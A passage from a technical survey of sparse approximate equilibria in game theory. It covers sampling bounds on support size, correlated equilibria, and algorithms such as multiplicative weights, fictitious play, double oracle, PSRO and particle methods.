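Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, handle this by sampling both players at once. Suppose each player has n pure strategies and payoffs in [0,1]. John Nash proved that an exact equilibrium exists. Draw k strategies from each player's part of it, and let each player choose uniformly from the resulting list. For this pair to be an ε-Nash equilibrium, it is enough that:

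- each player's payoff, when the two lists play each other, is within ε/2 of that player's equilibrium payoff
- each of a player's n pure strategies gains less than ε/2 when the opponent switches from the equilibrium strategy to the list.

The second condition resembles the one in the zero-sum proof, but it must now hold for both players. The first condition is new and compares two random lists with each other, so Lipton and colleagues replace the players' strategies one at a time and allow an error of ε/4 for each replacement. By their bounds, all the conditions hold together with positive probability when k ≥ 12·ln(n)/ε². Each player's payoff then stays within ε of the original equilibrium payoff, so short lists can approximate the payoffs of every equilibrium of the game.

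Lipton and colleagues wrote that this did not seem to follow directly from the zero-sum theorem. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) argues that it follows immediately from Althöfer's work. That is correct for two players if we start from the general form of Althöfer's theorem, in which a short list of pure strategies approximates any mixed strategy against every reply.

Suppose each player's list is sampled from that player's equilibrium strategy, and that switching from the equilibrium strategy to the list changes the opponent's payoff from each pure strategy by less than ε/2. Every strategy on the first player's list is a best reply to the second player's equilibrium strategy, because players in an exact equilibrium use only best replies. When the second player switches to their own list, the payoff of each strategy on the first player's list falls by less than ε/2 and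 the payoff of any alternative rises by less than ε/2, so each listed strategy is still within ε of the best reply.

We can choose the two lists separately, and any k greater than 2·ln(2n)/ε² works. For a million strategies and ε = 0.1, this gives 2,902 strategies per player, compared with 16,579 from the formula of Lipton and colleagues.

With more than two players this shortcut fails, because a player's payoff depends on several lists at once. For m players, Lipton and colleagues need lists of length 3m²·ln(m²n)/ε². Babichenko and colleagues reduced the dependence on m to a logarithm. When m players have lists of length k, the k^m combinations of entries are not independent, but they can be grouped into sets of k that share no entries by moving one step along every list at once. Hoeffding's inequality applies within each group, and Markov's inequality bounds the fraction of groups with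 a large error. For 100 players with 100 strategies each and ε = 0.1, the list length falls from about 41 million to 10,874.

### Searching for short lists

Because short lists are enough, a simple algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium by trying every pair of k-uniform strategies and checking whether any pure deviation gains more than ε. With k proportional to ln(n)/ε², the number of pairs is n^(O(ln(n)/ε²)). Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with n. Lipton and colleagues believed it was the first algorithm for the problem to run in less than exponential time. It is not practical, since even with n = 100 and ε = 0.1 there are about 10^430 pairs.

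Babichenko (2018), in *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, describes a case in which random guessing finds an approximate equilibrium quickly. Suppose some equilibrium of a two-player game gives no pure strategy a probability above 3/n. Any pair of lists of k strategies is then at most 3^(2k) times as likely to be drawn from that equilibrium as from the uniform distribution. Lists drawn from the equilibrium succeed at least half the time, so uniformly drawn lists succeed with probability at least 3^(−2k)/2. Since k is proportional to ln(n), the expected number of guesses is polynomial in n. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had proved this for two players, and Babichenko extended it to any fixed number of players.

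There is evidence that quasi-polynomial time is the best possible for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents a result by Aviad Rubinstein about PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, including finding a Nash equilibrium. If the hardest problems in PPAD require roughly exponential time, then finding an ε-Nash equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time for some constant ε. Zero-sum games are easier because linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

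### Well-supported equilibria

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player can put a little probability on a bad strategy. With ε = 0.1, for example, a player may play a strategy that earns 0 a tenth of the time when the best reply earns 1. A well-supported ε-equilibrium rules this out by requiring every pure strategy in use to earn within ε of the best reply.

The short lists in the two-player argument above also meet this stricter condition, because every entry is within ε of the best reply. Lists of order log(n)/ε² are therefore enough for both kinds of equilibrium, but the two kinds differ sharply when the error is large.

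Two strategies are always enough for a 1/2-Nash equilibrium. Let the first player take any strategy i, let j be the second player's best reply to i, and let i′ be the first player's best reply to j. The first player mixes i and i′ equally, and the second plays j. Each player is then playing a best reply at least half the time and loses at most 1 the rest of the time. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, note that doing better than 1/2 in every game requires supports larger than log n.

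*Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues, 2013) shows that, for well-supported equilibria, two strategies per player cannot guarantee any error below 1. Guaranteeing an error below 2/3 requires supports that grow at least as fast as the cube root of log n. The paper's game starts from a round-robin tournament with random results. The first player picks a competitor, and the second picks a set of k competitors. The second player wins if the set contains the first player's competitor, and the first wins if that competitor beat everyone in the set.

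If the first player uses at most k competitors, some set contains them all. If the second player uses at most k sets, they contain at most k² competitors, and in a large enough tournament some competitor beats all of them. So if each player uses at most k strategies, each has a reply that always wins, and in a well-supported equilibrium with ε below 2/3 every strategy in use must win more than a third of the time.

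A counting theorem then forces a cycle of four strategies, each winning against the one before. The cycle would consist of a competitor w, a set X containing w, a competitor z who has beaten everyone in X, and a set Y that contains z and whose members have all lost to w. Then w and z would each have beaten the other, which is impossible. Daskalakis and colleagues conjectured that three strategies per player always achieve an error of 2/3 when all payoffs are 0 or 1.

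### Correlated equilibria

So far the players have randomised independently. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε on average by using a switching rule, which specifies what to play after each recommendation. An ε-coarse correlated equilibrium requires this bound only for deviations in which a player commits to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation.

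The support size is now the number of action pairs that the mediator uses. Two independent players with s actions each produce s² pairs. A mediator could in principle use far fewer, because it can choose which actions to pair.

An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium can use few pairs of actions. In *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013) draw k pairs from an exact coarse correlated equilibrium and let the mediator choose uniformly among them. If each player has N actions, there are 2N possible deviations, and the gain from each on a random pair lies between −1 and 1 and is at most 0 on average. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, k > 2·ln(2N)/ε² is enough for some draw to give an ε-approximate equilibrium. For a million actions each and ε = 0.1, this gives 2,902 pairs, while two independent lists of 2,902 actions make about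 8.4 million pairs.

The order log(N)/ε² cannot be improved, because a coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game contains nearly optimal strategies for both players. Let U be the expected payoff to MAX when both follow the mediator, and let p and q be the distributions of MIN's and MAX's recommended actions. MAX cannot gain more than ε by deviating, so u(p,y) is at most U + ε for every y. Similarly, u(x,q) is at least U − ε for every x, so V is at least U − ε. Hence u(p,y) is at most V + 2ε for every y, which makes p 2ε-optimal. In Klein and Young's random games, p must then have a support of order log(N)/ε², and the mediator needs at least one pair for each action in that support.

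With only 2,902 pairs among a million actions, a player can infer from most recommendations exactly what the opponent will do. This does no harm if players have to decide before they hear the recommendation, but it does if they can react to it. In an example from Babichenko and colleagues, two players play matching pennies, and each also names a number from 1 to m that doesn't affect the payoff. The mediator gives both the same random number and tosses a separate fair coin for each player, which is an exact correlated equilibrium. In a sample of m pairs, about m/e numbers appear exactly once. A player who hears one of them knows the result of the opponent's coin toss, so the sample is far from an equilibrium.

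The union bound fails here too, because a player with N actions has N^N switching rules, whose logarithm is N·ln(N). Babichenko and colleagues avoid this by starting from an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only b actions, with b of order log(N)/ε². Only N^b switching rules then matter for each player, and a sample of order b·log(N)/ε² = log²(N)/ε⁴ pairs works. For two players this is no better than pairing two independent lists in every possible way, but for more players it is much better.

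*Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves that log²(N)/ε⁴ is the best possible order for the number of pairs, even in zero-sum games. When the mediator uses k ≤ √N pairs, the gain from deviating in the worst game is of the order of √(log N)/k^(1/4) or a constant, whichever is smaller. Correlation therefore reduces the number of pairs by at most a constant factor compared with two independent players.

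Their hard games again have random payoffs, which are +1 or −1 before rescaling. When the two players' gains from deviating are added, the payoffs from following the mediator cancel because they sum to zero. The total then depends only on how well each player could do by replying to the information in each recommendation. If a recommendation leaves s equally likely actions for the opponent, the best of N random replies gains about √(log(N)/s), as in Klein and Young's games. Keeping this gain below ε therefore requires s to be of order log(N)/ε².

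This has to hold for both players. Each recommendation to MAX must leave at least s possible actions for MIN, so the mediator uses at least s of MIN's actions. Each of those must appear with at least s of MAX's actions, so there are at least s² pairs. To cover unequal probabilities as well, the full proof uses an inequality by Ron Blei, which bounds how concentrated a table of numbers is in terms of its rows and columns.

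The theorem covers values of ε between an unspecified constant times √(log N)/N^(1/8) and another unspecified constant. For a million actions, √(log N)/N^(1/8) is about 0.66, so the result mainly concerns much larger games. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a symmetric version of Althöfer's game already requires order log²(N) pairs for small constant ε. For instance, each player could hide a coin and also open half of the other player's boxes. If a recommendation narrows the location of the opponent's coin to at most half of the boxes, the player can open all of them, so most recommendations must leave more than half possible. The random games add the dependence on ε.

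The result also limits how soon a record of past play can be an ε-correlated equilibrium. After T rounds the record contains at most T different pairs, so in these games T must be at least of order log²(N)/ε⁴.

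## Computing a finite mixture

The sampling proof draws MIN's list from an optimal strategy p, which is unknown in the games where a short list is most useful. When both players have few pure strategies, a linear program finds p and MIN can play it directly. In larger games, the practical algorithms build a mixture step by step, and most need only a way to find one player's best reply to a given mixture of the other's.

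### Multiplicative weights

Suppose MAX has c pure strategies and MIN has any number. The multiplicative weights algorithm gives each of MAX's strategies a weight, initially 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Divide the weights by their sum to get a mixed strategy q for MAX.
2. Find MIN's best reply x to q and add it to MIN's list.
3. Multiply the weight of each strategy y by e^(η·u(x,y)), where the step size η is 4ε.

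At the end, MIN picks a strategy uniformly at random from the list, which may contain repeats. For ε = 0.1, step 3 raises the weight of a reply that earns 1 against x by about 49% and leaves the weight of a reply that earns 0 unchanged. Weight therefore builds up on the replies that do best against the list, and MIN's next strategy has to do well against those.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at c. MIN can hold any mixed strategy of MAX to V or less, so u(x,q) ≤ V in every round. Hoeffding's inequality rests on the fact that a random number Z between 0 and 1 with mean m satisfies E[e^(ηZ)] ≤ e^(ηm + η²/8). If Z is the payoff of x against a random draw from q, this means that each round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(ηV + η²/8). After T rounds, the weight of a single reply y is e^(η·(u(x₁,y) + … + u(x_T,y))), which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and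 dividing by ηT gives

(u(x₁,y) + … + u(x_T,y)) / T ≤ V + ln(c)/(ηT) + η/8.

With η = 4ε, the last term is ε/2, and the term before it is at most ε/2 once T reaches ln(c)/(2ε²), so the list is then ε-optimal. For a million replies and ε = 0.1, this takes 691 rounds, the same number as in the sampling theorem. The algorithm therefore gives a second proof of that theorem and also produces the list.

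Textbooks usually state the bound in terms of regret, which is how much more MAX's best single strategy would have earned over the T rounds than the weighted mixtures did. With the best step size for a given T, the regret is at most √(T·ln(c)/2). The bound on regret per round is therefore √(ln(c)/(2T)), which falls to ε at the same T. Hellerstein and colleagues credit the algorithm for games to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who published it in the 1990s.

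In the game where MAX wins by picking the same box as MIN out of a million, MIN's best reply is always a box with the smallest weight, so the list does not yet contain it. After 691 rounds the list has 691 different boxes, and MAX wins with probability 1/691, or about 0.0014, which is much better than the guarantee of 0.1.

The algorithm also bounds its error without using V. Let A be the average of u(x,q) over the rounds, and let B be the highest average payoff of any reply against MIN's list. Then A ≤ V ≤ B, and the proof gives B − A ≤ ε. The average of MAX's mixed strategies over all rounds is ε-optimal for MAX, so one run produces strategies for both players.

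MIN can have a very large number of strategies, as long as its best reply is easy to find. In the search game with 1,000 boxes, the searcher's best reply to a given hiding distribution is to open the boxes in decreasing order of probability divided by cost. Each round takes one sort, and after 346 rounds the searcher is within one tenth of the payoff range from the game's value.

If the search finds only a reply whose payoff is within a factor α of the best, the proof still works with αV in place of V. Hellerstein and colleagues also adapt the algorithm to relative error. They describe an alternative that uses the ellipsoid method for linear programs. It runs in polynomial time but is too slow for practical use.

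### Removing the chance from the sampling proof

The two counts agree because the algorithm follows the sampling proof but replaces the random draws with deliberate choices. In the sampling proof, the expected number of replies against which a random list fails is at most c·e^(−2kε²). Suppose MIN fixes the first t strategies of the list and would draw the remaining k − t from p. The expected number of failures is then at most the total weight from the previous proof times a factor that depends only on t, k, ε and V.

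A random draw from p does not raise this bound on average, so at least one pure strategy does not raise it. MIN can choose the strategy that adds least to the total weight and repeat until the list is full. The bound starts below 1 and never rises, so the finished list does not fail against any reply. MIN does not need to know the optimal strategy p, because the proof uses it only through u(p,y) ≤ V, and V is the same for every y.

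Computer scientists call this the method of conditional probabilities. Neal Young, Lipton's co-author on the sampling theorem, used it to derive a greedy algorithm with a relative-error guarantee, which algnotes describes. In each round, the algorithm gives each of MAX's replies a weight of (1 + ε)^P, where P is the total payoff that reply has earned so far, and MIN plays the best response to those weights. After 2·ln(c)/(Vε²) rounds, MIN's loss is at most (1 + ε)V. If V is unknown, the algorithm can stop as soon as the loss of MIN's list is at most 1 + ε times the payoff that MAX's current weights guarantee.

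When V is tiny, this takes very many rounds. A refinement by Naveen Garg and Jochen Könemann varies the amount of probability added in each round and needs only on the order of c·ln(c)/ε² rounds, whatever V is. For additive error, the random games of Klein and Young imply that no method that adds one pure strategy per round can use far fewer rounds than multiplicative weights in the worst case.

### Too many replies to weigh

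If MAX's set is infinite and the payoff is Lipschitz in y, the algorithm can put its weights on the points of a net. The number of rounds stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the covering number. But each round updates every weight, so the algorithm has to write down the whole net, which the sampling proof never does. In the ten-dimensional example, storing one eight-byte number for each point of the net would take about 780,000 terabytes. For the discriminator with a million parameters, the number of points in the net has about five million digits.

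The weights have a short formula, since the weight of y depends only on its total payoff against MIN's list. The list is enough to compute any single weight, but finding MIN's best reply requires a weighted average over all replies y. One can instead draw random replies with probability proportional to their weights and average over the draws. Ya-Ping Hsieh, Chen Liu and Volkan Cevher did this for GANs in 2019 with Langevin dynamics, in which a point moves uphill on the payoff with random noise added to its motion. The point can take a very long time to get from one peak of the payoff to another.

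### Fictitious play

As the step size η grows, the weights concentrate on the reply with the highest total payoff so far. In the limit, MAX plays the best reply to the average of MIN's past choices. If MIN does the same with MAX's past choices, the result is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. It needs no weights, so it can run on infinite strategy sets if both best replies are computable. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in finite zero-sum games the frequencies of the players' past choices converge to the set of optimal strategies.

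In fictitious play, a player's average strategy need not converge to a single strategy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves this for games in which one player's optimal strategies form a set of positive volume and each of those strategies uses every pure strategy. The player must start outside that set, which is always the case for a player with no prior beliefs. The result holds however the players break ties.

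In one such game, MAX picks 1 or 2. MIN either names a number and pays 1 if it matches, or pays a flat 1/4. The value is 1/4, and MAX plays optimally by choosing 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. In fictitious play, MAX's share of 1s rises past 3/4, MIN starts naming 2, and MAX switches to 2 until the share falls below 1/4. Each swing takes about twice as many rounds as all the earlier rounds combined, and the swings continue indefinitely. They do little harm here because every share from 1/4 to 3/4 is optimal, but a program that waits for the frequencies to settle would never stop.

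### The double oracle algorithm

Fictitious play gives every past choice equal weight, including the poor early ones. The double oracle algorithm also collects best replies, but it recomputes the best probabilities in every round. H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced it for finite games in 2003, and Adam and colleagues extended it to continuous payoffs on compact sets. It starts with a finite set of strategies for each player and repeats this loop:

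1. Solve the finite game on the current sets by linear programming, which gives mixtures p for MIN and q for MAX.
2. Find MAX's best reply to p and MIN's best reply to q, searching the full infinite sets.
3. Stop if the payoffs of these two replies differ by at most ε. Otherwise add both replies to the sets.

The stopping rule works because MAX's best reply to p gives MAX a payoff of at least V, and MIN's best reply to q gives MAX a payoff of at most V. If the two payoffs are within ε of each other, both p and q are ε-optimal.

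In the distance game |x−y|, suppose MIN starts with the single number 0.3 and MAX with 0.6. MAX's best reply is 1, with payoff 0.7, and MIN's is 0.6, with payoff 0. In the enlarged game, MIN plays 0.6 and MAX plays 1. MAX's best reply is now 0, with payoff 0.6, and MIN's is 1, with payoff 0. In the third round, MAX mixes 0 and 1 equally, and MIN can play 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3. Both best replies now have payoff 0.5, so the algorithm stops with an exact equilibrium.

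Adam and colleagues prove that the loop ends after finitely many rounds if ε > 0. If ε = 0, it may run forever, but its mixtures always have a convergent subsequence, and every such subsequence converges to an equilibrium. The gap between the two payoffs goes to 0, though not necessarily steadily.

They leave the speed of convergence as an open problem, but a crude bound follows if the payoff is L-Lipschitz in both strategies. Whenever the loop continues, at least one player's new reply improves on the value of the current finite game by more than ε/2. None of that player's old strategies does, so the new one is more than ε/(2L) away from all of them. The number of rounds is therefore at most the sum of the two strategy sets' covering numbers at radius ε/(4L). For two ten-dimensional cubes with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 20 trillion rounds.

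Adam and colleagues compared the algorithm with fictitious play on a laptop. The algorithm was much faster on both a polynomial game and a game with a more irregular trigonometric payoff. In the trigonometric game, it found a mixed strategy supported on four points for one player, while fictitious play seemed to approach a continuous distribution with peaks at the same four points.

They also solved the continuous variant of Colonel Blotto with up to ten battlefields, using a mixed-integer program to find the best replies. The result depended heavily on the starting sets. With three battlefields, starting from the three allocations that put all force on one field was much faster than starting from a random allocation. With that start, all later replies stayed on a regular grid with the same spacing as the payoff's ramp.

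In other games, the double oracle algorithm can need exponentially many rounds. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* for two kinds of sequential game. It happens in partially observable stochastic games however the algorithm breaks ties, and in extensive-form games, which are played on a tree of moves, if the algorithm breaks ties unfavorably.

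Assos and colleagues give a variant that needs a bounded number of best replies and does not require continuity or compactness. The players take turns adding strategies instead of adding them at the same time. On its turn, MIN considers the game in which MIN may use any strategy and MAX may use only the current finite set. MIN computes an approximate equilibrium of this game with multiplicative weights on MAX's set, then adds the strategies it uses in that equilibrium to its own finite set. This lowers the value of the finite game. MAX then does the same with the roles reversed, which raises the value. The algorithm stops when neither player can change the value by more than about ε.

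As in the proof by Hanneke and colleagues, a long run would produce a large triangular subgame. The algorithm stops because a game with a finite sequential fat-shattering dimension at margins of order ε cannot contain arbitrarily large triangular subgames. The bound on the number of best replies is exponential in this dimension divided by ε². For ε = 0.1, the bound would be e^100, or about 10^43, even if the dimension and the unspecified constant were both 1.

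### Learned best replies

In games such as poker, a pure strategy is a complete plan for every situation, and even one best reply is hard to compute. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that runs the double oracle loop with replies that a neural network learns by reinforcement learning. Each reply takes a lot of computation, so the choice of which one to add next matters a great deal.

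Most versions of the loop compute a mixture from the payoffs among the strategies collected so far and add the best reply to it. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every such rule and every N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies per player in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies. Some of these games have a pure-strategy equilibrium that a rule with information about the whole game would find within three rounds.

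Their own method trains several candidate replies to different mixtures in each round. It estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each candidate, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. Exploitability here is the average of what the two players could gain by deviating. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the estimated exploitability was 0.046 after about 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.132 for the best of the other 12 methods. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, standard PSRO was slightly better.

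### Moving the points as well as the weights

The algorithms so far add strategies to a list and never change them. When the payoff has a gradient, particle methods can instead fix the number of points in each player's mixture and adjust their positions and probabilities. The probabilities change as in multiplicative weights, and each of MIN's points moves a small step in the direction that lowers its expected payoff against MAX's mixture. MIX+GAN is similar, with five generators as MIN's points.

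If both players take such steps at the same time, they can circle around an equilibrium or drift away from it. For the payoff xy with pure strategies and step size η, each pair of steps multiplies the distance from the equilibrium (0,0) by √(1 + η²). If each player instead evaluates the gradient at the point where both players will be after the step, each pair of steps divides the distance by the same factor.

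Wang and Chizat (2023), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, apply this correction to both positions and probabilities. The next point is not known in advance, so they predict it with an ordinary step and then take the real step using the gradient at the predicted point. They prove that, from a start close enough to the equilibrium, the error after t steps is at most a constant times (1 − κ)^t, for some κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.01, this bound falls tenfold every 230 steps, whereas multiplicative weights must multiply its total number of rounds by a hundred for each tenfold reduction.

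The theorem has six assumptions:

- Both strategy sets are tori, which are cubes whose opposite faces are joined.
- The payoff has Lipschitz second derivatives.
- The equilibrium is unique.
- It has finite support.
- Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, only the points in a player's support achieve the value.
- At those points the expected payoff curves strictly, so that moving a point slightly makes it worse to second order.

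The cosine game on the circle has many equilibria, so it violates the uniqueness assumption. Users generally cannot check the last two assumptions until they have found the equilibrium.

The proof also requires a small initial error, of order η^(17/4), which for η = 0.1 is about 0.00006 times a constant. Wang and Chizat suggest a warm-up phase that starts with many random points, keeps them fixed and adjusts only their probabilities. But an error of δ then requires about (1/δ)^d points in d dimensions, so in the worst case the warm-up needs about as many points as a grid. Averaging over the rounds, as multiplicative weights does, would not help either, because the points move and the average would include every position they had.

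The result requires changing both the probabilities and the positions of the points. If only the probabilities change, the method solves the game restricted to the initial points, so those points limit its accuracy. If only the positions change and all n points keep probability 1/n, the mixture is n-uniform and cannot match an equilibrium whose probabilities are not multiples of 1/n.

### Infinitely many particles

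To study particle methods with very many points, mathematicians replace the points with a continuous distribution that flows over the strategy set. They often add random noise to the movement, at a level τ called the temperature. The noise has the same effect as rewarding each player for spreading out, measured by entropy. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium, in which MIN plays x with probability density proportional to e^(−u(x,q)/τ), where q is MAX's strategy. This density is positive everywhere, so the equilibrium is not a finite mixture, but many particles can approximate it.

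Until recently, proofs that these flows converge from any starting point mostly required one player to move much faster than the other. In *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, Lu and Monmarché (2025) let both players move at the same speed, but each responds to an average of the other's past distributions, weighted toward recent ones. If this average changes slowly enough, the flow converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the modified game. If the temperature also falls to 0 logarithmically, the flow approaches an equilibrium of the original game. This cooling is very slow because each halving of the temperature roughly squares the elapsed time.

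Without the averaging, convergence is less assured. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) studies exponential convergence from starting points near the equilibrium, and *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) studies oscillating solutions of the flow.

A mixture of Gaussians is a continuous distribution described by finitely many numbers. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, train a neural network that outputs the centres, widths and probabilities of several Gaussians for each decision. The network improves by playing against itself, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy that is updated periodically. Plain gradient steps fail to converge even for the payoff xy, and the penalty addresses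 this problem, as the correction does in Wang and Chizat's method.

The convergence theorem covers only a single Gaussian per player, in games that have a pure equilibrium because the payoff is convex for one player and concave for the other. The evidence for mixtures is experimental. In sequential games, the method matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. With longer training, PSRO came closer to equilibrium because it keeps adding components, while the mixture has a fixed number. After four days of training on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the method played about even with Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 900,000 hands.

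### The best mixture of k strategies

None of these algorithms finds the best mixture for a given length. A security agency might be willing to run only three patrol routes, so a bound of 691 would not help it. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* studies the best mixture of at most k pure strategies, with any probabilities. Finding this mixture is NP-hard, although without the limit a linear program solves the same game in polynomial time.

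The best support can change completely as k grows, which is part of the difficulty. In the paper's example, the strategies form groups of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to N. Within a group of size i, the players play a version of matching pennies with i options, which is fair to the player with the limit only if that player mixes all i of them. Larger groups give a higher bonus. The best support of size k is therefore the whole group of size k, which shares no strategies with the best support for any other k. With N = 100, the game has 5,049 strategies and 99 best supports.

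A greedy method that adds one strategy at a time can't follow such changes. It may also stop too early, because an extra strategy can be useless until others are added. In the coin-hiding game with ten boxes, of which MAX opens five, MAX always finds the coin if MIN uses five boxes or fewer. The probability that MAX finds it falls to 5/6 if MIN uses six boxes and to 1/2 if MIN uses all ten. The double oracle algorithm has a similar problem, since its sets would need on the order of k² strategies to contain the best support of every size up to k.

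The paper uses a mixed-integer program with an on/off variable for each pure strategy. If the opponent has many replies, it adds them gradually. In random zero-sum games with 80 strategies per player, about a quarter of the equilibrium's support gained 90% of the possible improvement over a single pure strategy. In a game based on a university campus, where a professor tries to intercept a student who has stolen exam questions, three paths gained over 90% of the possible improvement. The programs took longest to solve for intermediate values of k, the number of pure strategies allowed in the mixture.

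Equal probabilities do substantially worse than the best ones at these lengths. In some larger patrol games, three paths with the best probabilities achieved over 95% of the improvement, while three with equal probabilities achieved less than 80%. With equal probabilities, a longer list can be worse than a shorter one. In matching pennies, the best list of two strategies limits MAX's expected payoff to 1/2, but the best list of three limits it only to 2/3.

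### Checking a mixture

The double oracle algorithm's stopping rule can certify any pair of mixtures p and q, whichever method produced them. The payoff of MAX's best reply to p minus the payoff of MIN's best reply to q is an upper bound on the error of both. Computing this bound requires solving two optimisation problems, each over a whole strategy set. If the sets are finite and small, this is simple arithmetic. Some infinite or very large games have enough structure to solve these problems exactly, for example by sorting in the search game and by a mixed-integer program in Blotto.

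For a general Lipschitz payoff, one can bound the maximum of p from above by evaluating p at every point of a net of radius r and adding Lr to the largest value. In high dimensions the net has far too many points to check, but in one dimension the method is easy. Adam and colleagues computed their one-dimensional best replies by choosing the best point of a uniform grid. For a strict guarantee, one would add the grid's error to the gap in the stopping rule.

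Gradient ascent and reinforcement learning can search much larger sets, but they may miss the best reply. Finding a strong reply proves that a mixture is weak, but the mixture may still be weak if the search finds none, because a search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In the sequential Blotto games that Kubíček and colleagues studied, some estimates of exploitability were negative. True exploitability is never negative, so the learned replies in those cases were worse than the strategies they were meant to exploit. They tested their poker strategy with local best response, a search designed for poker. It lost about 1,600 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which gives a lower bound of about −1,600 on exploitability. Every strategy satisfies that bound, so the test doesn't show how exploitable this one is.
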